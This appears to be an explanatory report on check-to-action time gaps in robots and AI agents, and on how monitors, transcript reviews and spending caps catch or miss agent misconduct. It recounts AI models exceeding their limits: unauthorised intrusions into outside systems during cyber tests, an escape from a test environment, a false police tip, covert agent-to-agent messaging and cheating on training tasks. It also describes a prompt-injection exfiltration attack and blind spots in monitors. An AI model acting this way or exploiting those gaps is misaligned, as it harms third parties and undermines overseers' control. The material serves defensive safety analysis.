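Planners therefore often use simpler shapes that are certain to contain the swept volume. *MR-SPITE* (2026) describes a method that calculates these shapes in advance, one for each link of a robot arm, because a single shape around the whole arm would be much looser. If the shapes for a motion are clear of all obstacles, the planner can skip every pose check on that motion. If any of them overlaps an obstacle, the robot may still be safe, so the planner falls back on a slower collision checker, whose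 accuracy then limits the guarantee for that motion.

With several robots, timing matters too, because two robots can safely use the same space at different times. MR-SPITE divides their motions into time intervals and compares only the intervals that overlap.

Planners can also calculate the moment of first contact by solving equations. *Continuous Collision Detection for Composite Quadric Models* (2013) does this for objects built from simple curved surfaces.

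### Conservative advancement

Conservative advancement applies the self-triggered controller's timing rule to a simulated motion. If the robot's clearance is d and no point on it can approach an obstacle faster than v, it cannot collide within the next d/v seconds. The planner advances the simulated robot along the path by that much time, measures the clearance again and repeats until it reaches the end.

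For a robot arm, joint angles can take the place of time. *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) finds the distance rᵢ from each joint's axis to the farthest part of the arm beyond it, and combines these distances into

L = √(r₁² + r₂² + …).

If the joints turn by a combined angle θ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), no point on the arm moves more than Lθ, where L depends on the arm's dimensions. With a clearance of d, any combined turn smaller than d/L is therefore safe. On an arm with two half-metre links, points can be up to 1 m from the first joint and 0.5 m from the second, so L = √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 m per radian. The arm can safely turn by a combined 20° when its clearance is 0.4 m, but only 5° when it is 0.1 m.

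The steps are shorter near obstacles and leave no part of the path unchecked. For a robot with 14 joints, certifying a path took about 200 distance measurements at 2.3 milliseconds each, or just under half a second. Most of the measurements were close to obstacles.

If the path touches an obstacle, the steps shrink towards zero, as the self-triggered controller's waits do near the wall. Requiring a minimum clearance, such as 1 cm, again prevents this, but the planner then rejects safe paths that pass closer than that.

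### From the plan to the actual motion

*Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) plans paths for a four-legged robot as polynomials in time, so the robot's squared distance from an obstacle is also a polynomial. Over any interval, that polynomial is a weighted average of a few fixed coefficients, with weights that vary over time but are never negative. If every coefficient is above the safety limit, the squared distance stays above it throughout the interval. Even a plan that is safe at every instant still depends on the robot following it and the obstacles behaving as expected.

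This test can also reject a safe path. If the braking cart had started 0.2 m from its line instead of 0.1 m, its clearance would have been 0.2 − t + 2t², which is never less than 0.075 m. Over the half second, the coefficients are 0.2, −0.05 and 0.2, so the path fails the test. If the planner splits the interval in half, the coefficients for the first half are 0.2, 0.075 and 0.075, and those for the second half are the same in reverse, so the path passes.

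For the four-legged robot, the guarantee covers the planned path and assumes the obstacles stay still until the next plan. A separate controller moves the legs and follows the planned velocities imperfectly, so the actual path can deviate from the plan. If the robot replans every 0.2 s, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can move 0.3 m between plans, and the safety margin has to cover both that distance and the tracking error. The planner can include a predicted path for the person in the same test, but the person may not follow it.

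## What goes wrong when an AI agent acts on an observation that is out of date?

An AI agent that acts on an old observation may apply the intended action to the wrong object, or do something its instructions no longer permit. It may click on an advertisement that has just appeared where a link was, or buy a ticket whose price has just gone up. Both decisions would have been correct if the agent had acted at once. The cause is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between checking a condition and acting on it.

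### A name that comes to mean something else

The problem is much older than AI agents. Bishop and Dilger (1996) note in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* that two earlier projects on operating system security had classed it as a timing flaw. Their main example is a UNIX program that can write to any file but should write only to files that its user could change. The program checks whether the user may write to /tmp/X. If so, it opens /tmp/X and writes.

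Checking a file and opening it are two separate requests, and the system looks up the file's name each time. If the name points to a different file by the second request, the program opens a file it never checked, which could be the system's password file.

According to Bishop and Dilger, such a flaw is exploitable only if the program leaves an interval between the check and the use, and someone untrusted can change the relevant facts during that interval. For example, the flaw is not exploitable if only trusted users can alter the directory that contains the file.

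A UNIX program can also refer to a file by its file descriptor, a number the system assigns when the program opens the file. The descriptor stays attached to that file even if the name later points to another one, so a program that checks and writes through the same descriptor is certain to use the same file for both. But another program can still change the file's contents, which can mislead a program that reads them.

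A more complete remedy is an atomic operation, which combines the check and the use in a single step that nothing else can interrupt. For example, a program can use one operation that creates a file only if no file of that name exists, instead of checking first and then creating it.

### The gap between tool calls

An ordinary program can check something and act on the result within a fraction of a millisecond, but an AI agent has to wait for a language model to interpret what it has observed and choose an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent on ten desktop tasks. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If a page changes at random moments, once every 30 seconds on average, the probability of a change during a 6.51-second gap is 1 − e^{−6.51/30}, or about 20%. For a gap of a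 tenth of a second, it is about 0.3%.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied what can change between an agent's tool calls. They built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from an existing collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks that needed only one tool call or were designed to test a different kind of attack, which left 66. In 56 of these, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read, such as a calendar entry, and that could have changed in the meantime. A harmful change was possible in those 56 tasks but did not necessarily happen.

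They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky plans. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tools.** A language model read the descriptions of the tools and marked the pairs that could form a risky check and use. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent itself planned.
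- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model does not have to interpret the first result before the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The monitor did badly because it was given only tool descriptions, and the risk depends on the task. Reading a calendar and then sending a message is harmless if the message is a birthday greeting, but risky if it offers someone a free slot. Fusing tools works much better, but only for pairs that someone has already identified. It also prevents the model from changing its plan after the first result. Unless the fused tool also locks the data, the data can still change in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

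With all three defences together, the share of the agent's runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a drop from eight of the 66 tasks to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also puzzling, since hand labelling had found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, because 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, the drop is little evidence about the vulnerabilities that the monitor missed. The results do show that shortening a gap is much easier than working out which gaps matter.

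### Three kinds of change on a web page

Web pages change often, usually without malice. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Forbes homepage, where a late-loading advertisement can cover part of the area a reader was about to click. They tested ten open-source agents on DynWeb, a benchmark with nine purpose-built cases and five on real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance.

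| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up appears where a link was | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, and the agent may pay at most $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's underlying structure, while the other seven click at a position on the screen. A screen position is like a file name, because the click goes to whatever is there at the time. A reference to a page element is more like a file descriptor, because the click follows the button if it moves and usually fails if the button disappears, instead of landing on something else. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still failed the layout tests, so how an agent acts mattered more here than how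 it sees the page.

Binding an action to an element doesn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button is still the right button. The agent decided to press it because of the price, which has since changed. The agent would have to make the price part of the action. Stock exchanges offer this as a limit order, an instruction to buy only at or below a stated price, which the exchange checks at the moment of sale.

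Expiry needs a different remedy, because checking an expired password again doesn't make it valid. The agent has to act faster or the password has to last longer. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent that only retries may keep failing if it always takes longer to plan than the password lasts.

### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues also propose a defence that works with existing browsers. While the model is planning, built-in browser features record changes to the page's structure and text, to attributes such as whether a button is enabled, and to the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record, and if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

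They added this validation to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without it, every case failed at least once. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no difference, since the agent still couldn't notice a change after it had looked. With validation, no case failed. The validation added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model's reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds.

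The page can still change in the 0.13 seconds or so between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate this risk by assuming that planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every duration in that range equally likely. The probability that a single page change lands in the gap is then at most 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, this happened in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change always came at the same time, and 3 of 1,000 when its timing was random.

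The perfect score counts only actions based on an outdated page, so an agent that refused to do anything would have scored just as well. Because every case was designed around a change that mattered, the cases don't measure how often the software cancels an action because of a harmless change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can cause an unnecessary interruption.

A check can also miss changes outside the data it examines. Xu's check for desktop agents compares screenshots and the list of open windows just before each action. It stopped the agent in all 180 trials with a visible change, but caught almost none of the invisible changes to a web page.

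### Which changes should stop an action?

Suppose an agent reads that a dataset passed its quality checks, but a colleague edits the record of those checks before the agent puts the data into use. The agent should carry on if the edit adds a note for the auditors, but stop if it marks the data as having failed. A check that only detects whether the record has changed treats both edits the same way.

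Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared different checks for sixteen operations of this kind on a real database. They placed both harmful and harmless changes in the gap before the write. Three of the checks were part of the write itself, so no change could occur between the check and the write.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
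|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Within the write: no logged change anywhere | 0% | 100% |
| Within the write: same version of this record | 0% | 80% |
| Within the write: safety condition still true | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was no better than none because the change always came just after it. When changes came at random times, the same check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the gap between the check and the write was so short. This fits the browser results. A short gap protects well against accidental changes, but much less against someone who can time a change to fall inside it.

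Testing the safety condition protects only against dangers that the designer has written down, even though it looks ideal in the table. Zheng and colleagues tried five unlisted dangers, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it, and all five got past this check. The version check stopped the three that altered the record, but not the two that involved separate database tables. In one of those two, another job had just started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. To prevent this, both the deletion and the other job had to lock the same record first. A version check is therefore a crude but useful safeguard when the list of conditions may be incomplete.

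The version number should come from the software that served the data, not from the model's request. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been given.

An agent whose action is blocked must still decide what to do next. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried the same unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time. These tests used small open models, and larger ones may respond differently.

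The web has no general equivalent of a conditional write. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer one, so that a click would take effect only if the button and the relevant details were unchanged. They also propose briefly freezing part of a page while the agent checks and clicks.

Some gaps last far longer than a few seconds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds the same weakness in several research areas that rarely cite each other: systems check something once and trust it forever. An agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that needed it, or keep trusting a tool whose description has changed since someone approved it. Permissions that expire with the subtask address the first problem, and rechecking the description before each use addresses the second.

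### Robots that act in blocks

A robot can have the same problem with a moving object. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model usually plans a block of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model uses a new image. This resembles a zero-order hold, except that the robot holds a short plan instead of a constant command.

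In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. At 20 actions per second, the robot takes 0.75 seconds to carry out a block of 15 actions. On a belt moving at 5 cm/s, the cube travels 3.75 cm in that time, so the robot will miss unless its plan allows for the movement. When Li and colleagues raised the rate to 30 actions per second, each block finished sooner, and one method's success rate at this belt speed rose from 13% to 93%. There were only 15 trials at each rate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

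Shorter blocks let the robot look more often, but it also has to wait for the model more often. With blocks of 10 actions, robots that stood still while the model was computing succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that kept moving succeeded in 60% to 75%. However, the object also moves while the model computes, so the first actions in a new plan may already be out of date when the robot receives it. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discards those actions and starts from the part of the plan that still applies. *RAVEL* (2026) instead produces actions sooner. On Xie and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded in 44.1% of trials, 8.6 percentage points more than *DynamicVLA*. Adding more recent camera images raised this to 46.9%.

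Some simulations hide the problem by pausing the world while the model computes. *FoveaWAM* (2026) compares 11 methods with and without the pause, and 9 of them change rank. A test of web agents on pages that never change would have the same defect.

Long blocks can also cause failures when nothing else in the scene is moving, because small errors build up until the robot looks again. In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the success rate rises and then falls as blocks get longer, and drops below 80% beyond 15 actions on most sets of tasks. But longer blocks require less computation. With blocks of 20 actions, the method in *When to Switch* (2026) cut the model's computing time by a factor of 3.7 and still outperformed the standard model with blocks of 5. At 40 actions, its success rate fell slightly below the standard model's.

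Success rises at first as blocks get longer, even though the shortest blocks use the freshest observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to the robot's memory. Most of these robots learn by imitating people but see only the last one or two camera frames. If a person paused before picking something up, the robot can't tell from two frames how long it has been pausing, and may never move on. A long block carries it through the pause. When Zeng and colleagues trained robots on scripted demonstrations in which each move depended only on what the robot could see, taking a new observation after every action worked best.

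They then gave robots a longer memory and tested them on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag:

| Frames in memory | Pill, blocks of 2 | Pill, blocks of 8 | Paper, blocks of 2 | Paper, blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the improvement in the best result, from 75% to 90% for the pill, could be chance. But in both real tasks and four simulated ones, robots with enough memory did best, or nearly so, when they looked often. Twelve frames worked less well than eight in the real tasks, probably because a robot needs more training data to use a longer history.

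No single block length suits every task. On one task in *PACE* (2026), the success rate peaked with blocks of about 6 actions, fell by nearly 40 percentage points at around 25, and peaked again near 35. On real robots, choosing the length according to the phase of the task gave a success rate of 70.4%, up from 50.7% when the robots always completed the full block.

Li and colleagues had less success with a method that ends a block early when the model's uncertainty about what to do is high. It never beat the best fixed length. The uncertainty can be low even when the object is about to move away, and it can be high merely because two actions are equally good. An event-triggered controller avoids this problem by testing a condition on the current state of the system, but it needs measurements while the block is running.

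## What happens inside a tool call or an output before a monitor sees it?

A monitor of an AI agent usually checks the agent's request to a tool and the tool's response, but does not observe what happens in between. A similar gap occurs when a user reads an answer as it is generated and the monitor checks it only once it is complete. Both gaps last seconds or minutes, but a violation can go unnoticed for months if nobody reviews the agent's work promptly.

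### One script, seen from two places

Suppose an agent runs a script that compiles a program and tests it.

| Time | What happens | What a tool-call monitor sees | What the operating system sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent runs the script | The command | A new process |
| 0.5 s | The script reads a settings file that contains a password | Nothing | An opened file |
| 2 s | It downloads a library | Nothing | A network connection |
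| 4 s | It creates a temporary file and deletes it | Nothing | A new file, then a deletion |
| 9 s | It starts a test server in the background | Nothing | Another new process |
| 12 s | The script ends | "Build succeeded" | The end of the first process |
| 5 min | The server, still running, contacts another machine | Nothing | A network connection |

All of this could be harmless, but the monitor would have seen the same command and the same result if the script had also sent the password to a stranger at 2 s. As with the private file that was briefly in a public folder, comparing the disk before and after the call might not reveal the leak. The last row shows a different problem, which is that the monitor treats the call as finished at 12 s although one of its processes is still running.

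The monitor could read the script before it runs, but this script downloads a library that the monitor hasn't read. Simpler checks on the command itself are often unreliable. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of gap.

Sometimes the software acts before the check is complete. Rashidi gives two examples from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the program asks whether to trust it. Early versions could run the project's code before the user answered. Another flaw let a malicious project send out private data, including access keys for Anthropic's models, before the user confirmed that they trusted it. Later versions fixed both flaws.

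### Recording events as they happen

Programs open files, start other programs and connect to other machines through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a recorder in the kernel can log these events as they happen. It has no sampling period, so it can log even very brief events.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recorder for AI agents, built with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The recorder also reads the messages between the agent and its language model, at the point where the agent's computer encrypts or decrypts them. A kernel log alone would show that a program wrote to a file, but not whether the agent had a reason to.

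The software links the two records in three ways. It tracks which process started which, so it can trace a process back to the agent even if another program started it. It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a message from the model. It also matches file names, web addresses and commands in the messages with those in the kernel events. The background server in the example contacts another machine minutes after the call, far outside the time window, but the process records would still connect it to the agent. A second language model then reads the combined log and judges whether the events fit the agent's task.

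Zheng, Yu and colleagues tested this on an agent that had to download and build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page, where a hidden message got the agent to send the file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. The recorder captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page visit to the file transfer. The second model gave the log a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

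This is one attack with no harmless builds for comparison, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Zheng, Yu and colleagues did not also run an ordinary tool-call monitor on the attack. The agent sent the file with a command of its own, so a careful reader of tool calls might have noticed the theft too. The log included the sending of the file, so the analysis detected the theft but did not prevent it.

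In two other cases, agents wasted effort. One agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake. In a team of six programming agents, some were waiting for files that others had locked, which is hard to see from any one agent's record.

The recorder slowed the agent only slightly:

| Task | Without recorder | With recorder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code collection | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
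| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The percentages are rough because each comes from only three runs, and a language model's response time can easily vary by a second or more. They also measure only the delay to the agent, not the cost of running the second model. That model runs in parallel with the agent, which keeps the delay small but lets the agent continue before the verdict arrives. Blocking a harmful action would require the agent to wait for the verdict.

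The software from Zheng, Yu and colleagues also records only the kinds of request selected as relevant, such as opening a file or connecting to a network, although they write that kernel monitoring leaves no system action unobserved. A log entry for an opened file does not by itself show what the program did with the contents.

There is little other work to compare this with. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review, only one is mainly about recording what an agent executed, while six are about access control and five about isolating agents from the rest of the system.

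### Text that appears before the check

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chat programs usually display them as they come. Suppose an answer has 600 tokens, the model writes 50 per second, and everything after the first 200 is harmful. This table compares four ways of checking it, ignoring the time that the checks themselves take:

| Method | Harmful tokens the user sees | Delay before text appears |
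|---|---|---|
| Display at once, check the finished answer | 400 | None |
| Hold the answer until the check is done | 0 | 12 s |
| Display at once, check every token, recognise harm after 30 harmful tokens | 30 | None |
| The same, but always hold back the latest 30 tokens | 0 | 0.6 s |

The held-back text in the last row works like the cart's safety margin. It has to be long enough for the monitor to recognise harm before the text is shown. We could calculate the cart's margin from its top speed, but language has no obvious equivalent of a top speed. Each step in a set of instructions can look harmless until a sentence near the end reveals their purpose, and by then the earlier steps are on the screen.

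The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents two types of monitor. One reads a complete request or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The other is a streaming version, with an extra output layer that assesses each token as the main model generates it. The Qwen Team reports that the streaming version is only modestly less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a monitor that judges a partial answer has less text to work from than one that judges the whole answer.

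The extra layer also saves computation. If a monitor designed for finished answers reprocessed the 600-token answer from the beginning after every token, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 600 = 180,300 tokens. A streaming monitor that keeps its results from earlier tokens would process only 600. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming monitors, describes another approach, called SCM, that typically applies a small classifier, or probe, to the numbers the main model computes as it writes.

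In that comparison, *NExT-Guard* counts an answer as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point in it. This gives one verdict per answer, which makes streaming monitors easy to compare with ordinary ones. But a monitor that triggers on the last token, when the user would already have seen almost the whole answer, scores as well as one that triggers on the first. The number of harmful tokens displayed before the stop has to be measured separately.

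The rule also shows why streaming monitors are prone to false alarms, since a single mistake can stop a harmless answer. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it stops 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 6%, of harmless 600-token answers. Mistakes probably come in clusters, which would lower this figure. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several unsafe verdicts in a row, but then the stop comes later. The Therac-25's dose monitor had the same tradeoff, since it cut off the beam only after three high readings.

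People also disagree about what counts as harmful. The finished-text version of Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team tested both modes on several collections of user requests and reported F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one collection, Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another, ToxicChat. An operator who uses one mode for everything will therefore do noticeably worse on some requests.

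Technical subjects are especially difficult for filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters Anthropic developed to block dangerous requests and answers, reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A chemist could hardly work with a filter that wrongly flags a quarter of such questions. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, but they need more computation for every answer.

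Anthropic's generally available models now have filters of this type. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware.

### Final states and whole trajectories

A tester can judge an agent by its whole trajectory or by its final state, for instance by checking whether a program now works. The goal of a task is usually an "eventually" rule, because the program has to work by the end. Most safety rules are "always" rules, such as never sending a password to a stranger. The final state can show whether the agent reached its goal, but it can show that the agent followed an "always" rule only if every violation would leave a lasting trace where the tester looks.

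How many violations a final-state test misses therefore depends on the type of violation. A test that compares the files before and after can catch every wrongly deleted file, but it can't catch a leaked password unless the leak also changed something on the machine. In the hidden-message attack on AgentSight's test agent, a tester who checked only whether the program had been built would have had no reason to notice that the agent had also sent a file to a stranger.

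Agents also take actions that nobody requested, and Rashidi cites a measurement in which they took harmless ones at rates of up to 17.1%. A test that checks only the result would tend to count such a run as a success, but the same agent might take a harmful extra step next time.

Developers usually record an agent's trajectory as a transcript of its messages, tool calls and results. Many also keep its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the chain of thought, among its internal precautions. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene.

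This works only if the written reasoning matches what the model is doing. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of its models' training signal, because a model trained on it might learn to hide its real reasoning. In spring 2026, the company found that configuration errors had let it into the signal in some training runs.

Even a complete transcript records only part of the trajectory. For the build script, it would contain only the command at 0 s and the message at 12 s, so a judge who read every word would miss the other five rows. Adding the operating system's events fills in much of the gap but also adds a lot to read. The recorder's log of the six-agent team still had 3,153 events after merging.

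### Violations that wait for a reviewer

Transcripts offer no protection until they are reviewed. Anthropic writes that before the summer of 2026 it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling works well for finding recurring faults but often misses single events. A reviewer who reads a random 10% of transcripts has a 90% chance of missing an incident that happens once. The same reviewer has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that appears in 22 transcripts, but by then it may have happened 22 times.

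Searching the rest later is difficult too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find them. The search, which an AI agent helped with, missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, which had happened in January.

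Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also notes that all four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The search might do worse on other types of incident, particularly any that showed none of the signs the initial scan looked for.

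The false police tip is a simpler case of delay. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used the page's form to tell the police that it might have information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The website had never forwarded it to them.

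This violation was visible in the text that the model submitted, not hidden inside a tool call, so a monitor could have read the false statement before the model sent the form. Once the form was sent, a review could only lead to an apology and a correction. Anthropic's own computers would not have shown the lasting effect, because the tip was in someone else's records.

A faster check might still have let the tip through if it tested only the written rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions did forbid the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. To block the tip, a monitor would have had to classify an invented murder tip as destructive or apply an unwritten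 rule.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

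### Moving the review closer to the action

After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its cybersecurity evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the review delay for violations the classifier recognises, but the gap inside a call remains, because a decision made before a script runs has to be based on the command and earlier events. Anthropic is also expanding its monitoring of the computers themselves and asking outside testers to continuously monitor network activity along with the model's thinking and actions. These measures are more relevant to the gap inside a call.

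OpenAI has also shortened its review. AINews reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor, which used the model GPT-5.4, reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. That is much shorter than 81 days, but the 30 minutes are counted from the end of the interaction. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first minute, the review may come almost eight and a half hours after the harmful action.

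OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. Probes examine the model's internal activity, a second model reviews the agent's behaviour, and an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow before people respond. The stated purpose is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. Layering makes it practical to check everything, because the check that needs the fewest resources can run on all traffic and the more demanding ones only on what looks suspicious. But if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, anything the probes miss goes no further, as in Anthropic's two-stage search. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic, which can reveal problems absent from the earlier incidents.

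A monitor also has to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and the safeguards it uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. There had been earlier signs. In May, agents had used an internal store of software packages to send each other messages, and in early July they had broken into it and caused an outage.

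Anthropic's four incidents also happened in tests without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic notes that such tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and run many thousands of times. Both companies therefore had some of their weakest protection in tests where they had good reason to expect this behaviour.

Even when a monitor detects a problem quickly, the response can be slow if people have to confirm every warning. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating, faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer.

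## Can harm between an AI agent's checkpoints be bounded in advance?

Some of this harm can be bounded in advance. If software outside the agent counts what the agent spends, holds back its changes or refuses certain requests, we can calculate the most harm those actions can do before the next checkpoint, however the language model behaves. Such limits replace the physical facts, such as top speed, that made guarantees possible for the cart. But they cover only the kinds of harm that someone thought to limit, and they prevent some useful work.

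### What the cart had and the agent lacks

The guarantees from control theory depend on four things. An agent with full access to a computer has none of them by default, but other software can provide substitutes.

| Ingredient | The cart | An unrestricted agent | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of what can happen next | It moves continuously along a track | One script can do anything the user's account allows | Permissions, sandboxes |
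| A rate bound | Its top speed is 2 m/s | One command can delete every file | Caps on spending, deletions or messages |
| A margin | It stops 0.2 m from the wall | There is no natural distance to a violation | A reserve, such as money left in an account |
| A safe fallback | It stands still | Stopping may leave a task half done | Rollback to an earlier state |

The lack of a distance measure causes the most trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because a bare tilde stands for that directory in a command. The right command and the disastrous one differ by a character or two. We could measure distance by the number of files changed, but one command can change them all, so the margin would have to cover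 the whole disk.

Baheri and Wei (2026) draw part of this comparison themselves in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treating the language model as a controller that nobody can analyse and the surrounding software as the process it controls. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) borrows another idea from control engineering, that restricting a complicated system's operating range can make it manageable. It proposes restricting only the safety-critical actions and checking those before they run.

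### A cap on spending

Money is the easiest case because it comes in units and a bank can refuse a payment. Suppose an agent may spend at most $50 per call, and a person reviews its work after every 20 calls. Between reviews it can lose at most

20 × $50 = $1,000.

This is the same calculation as multiplying the cart's top speed by its sampling period, with calls in place of seconds. It also gives a margin of $1,000, so an account that must never fall below $200 has to hold at least $1,200 at each review.

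The bound holds even if the model is careless, confused or under an attacker's control, provided the payment service enforces the cap. A cap that appears only in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee the bound. The service must also count payments, not calls. If each call can run a script that makes 100 payments of $50, the bound rises to $100,000. If the agent keeps working while the reviewer reads, each further call can cost another $50. A prepaid balance of $1,000 that only the reviewer can top up avoids both problems, as long as the service checks and deducts each payment in one atomic step.

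Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which rules a gate can enforce if it sees each action before it happens. One example is a cap on the total sent to each recipient per day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap. (This does not cap the overall total. With a limit of $50 per recipient, an agent that pays 100 recipients can spend $5,000 a day.)

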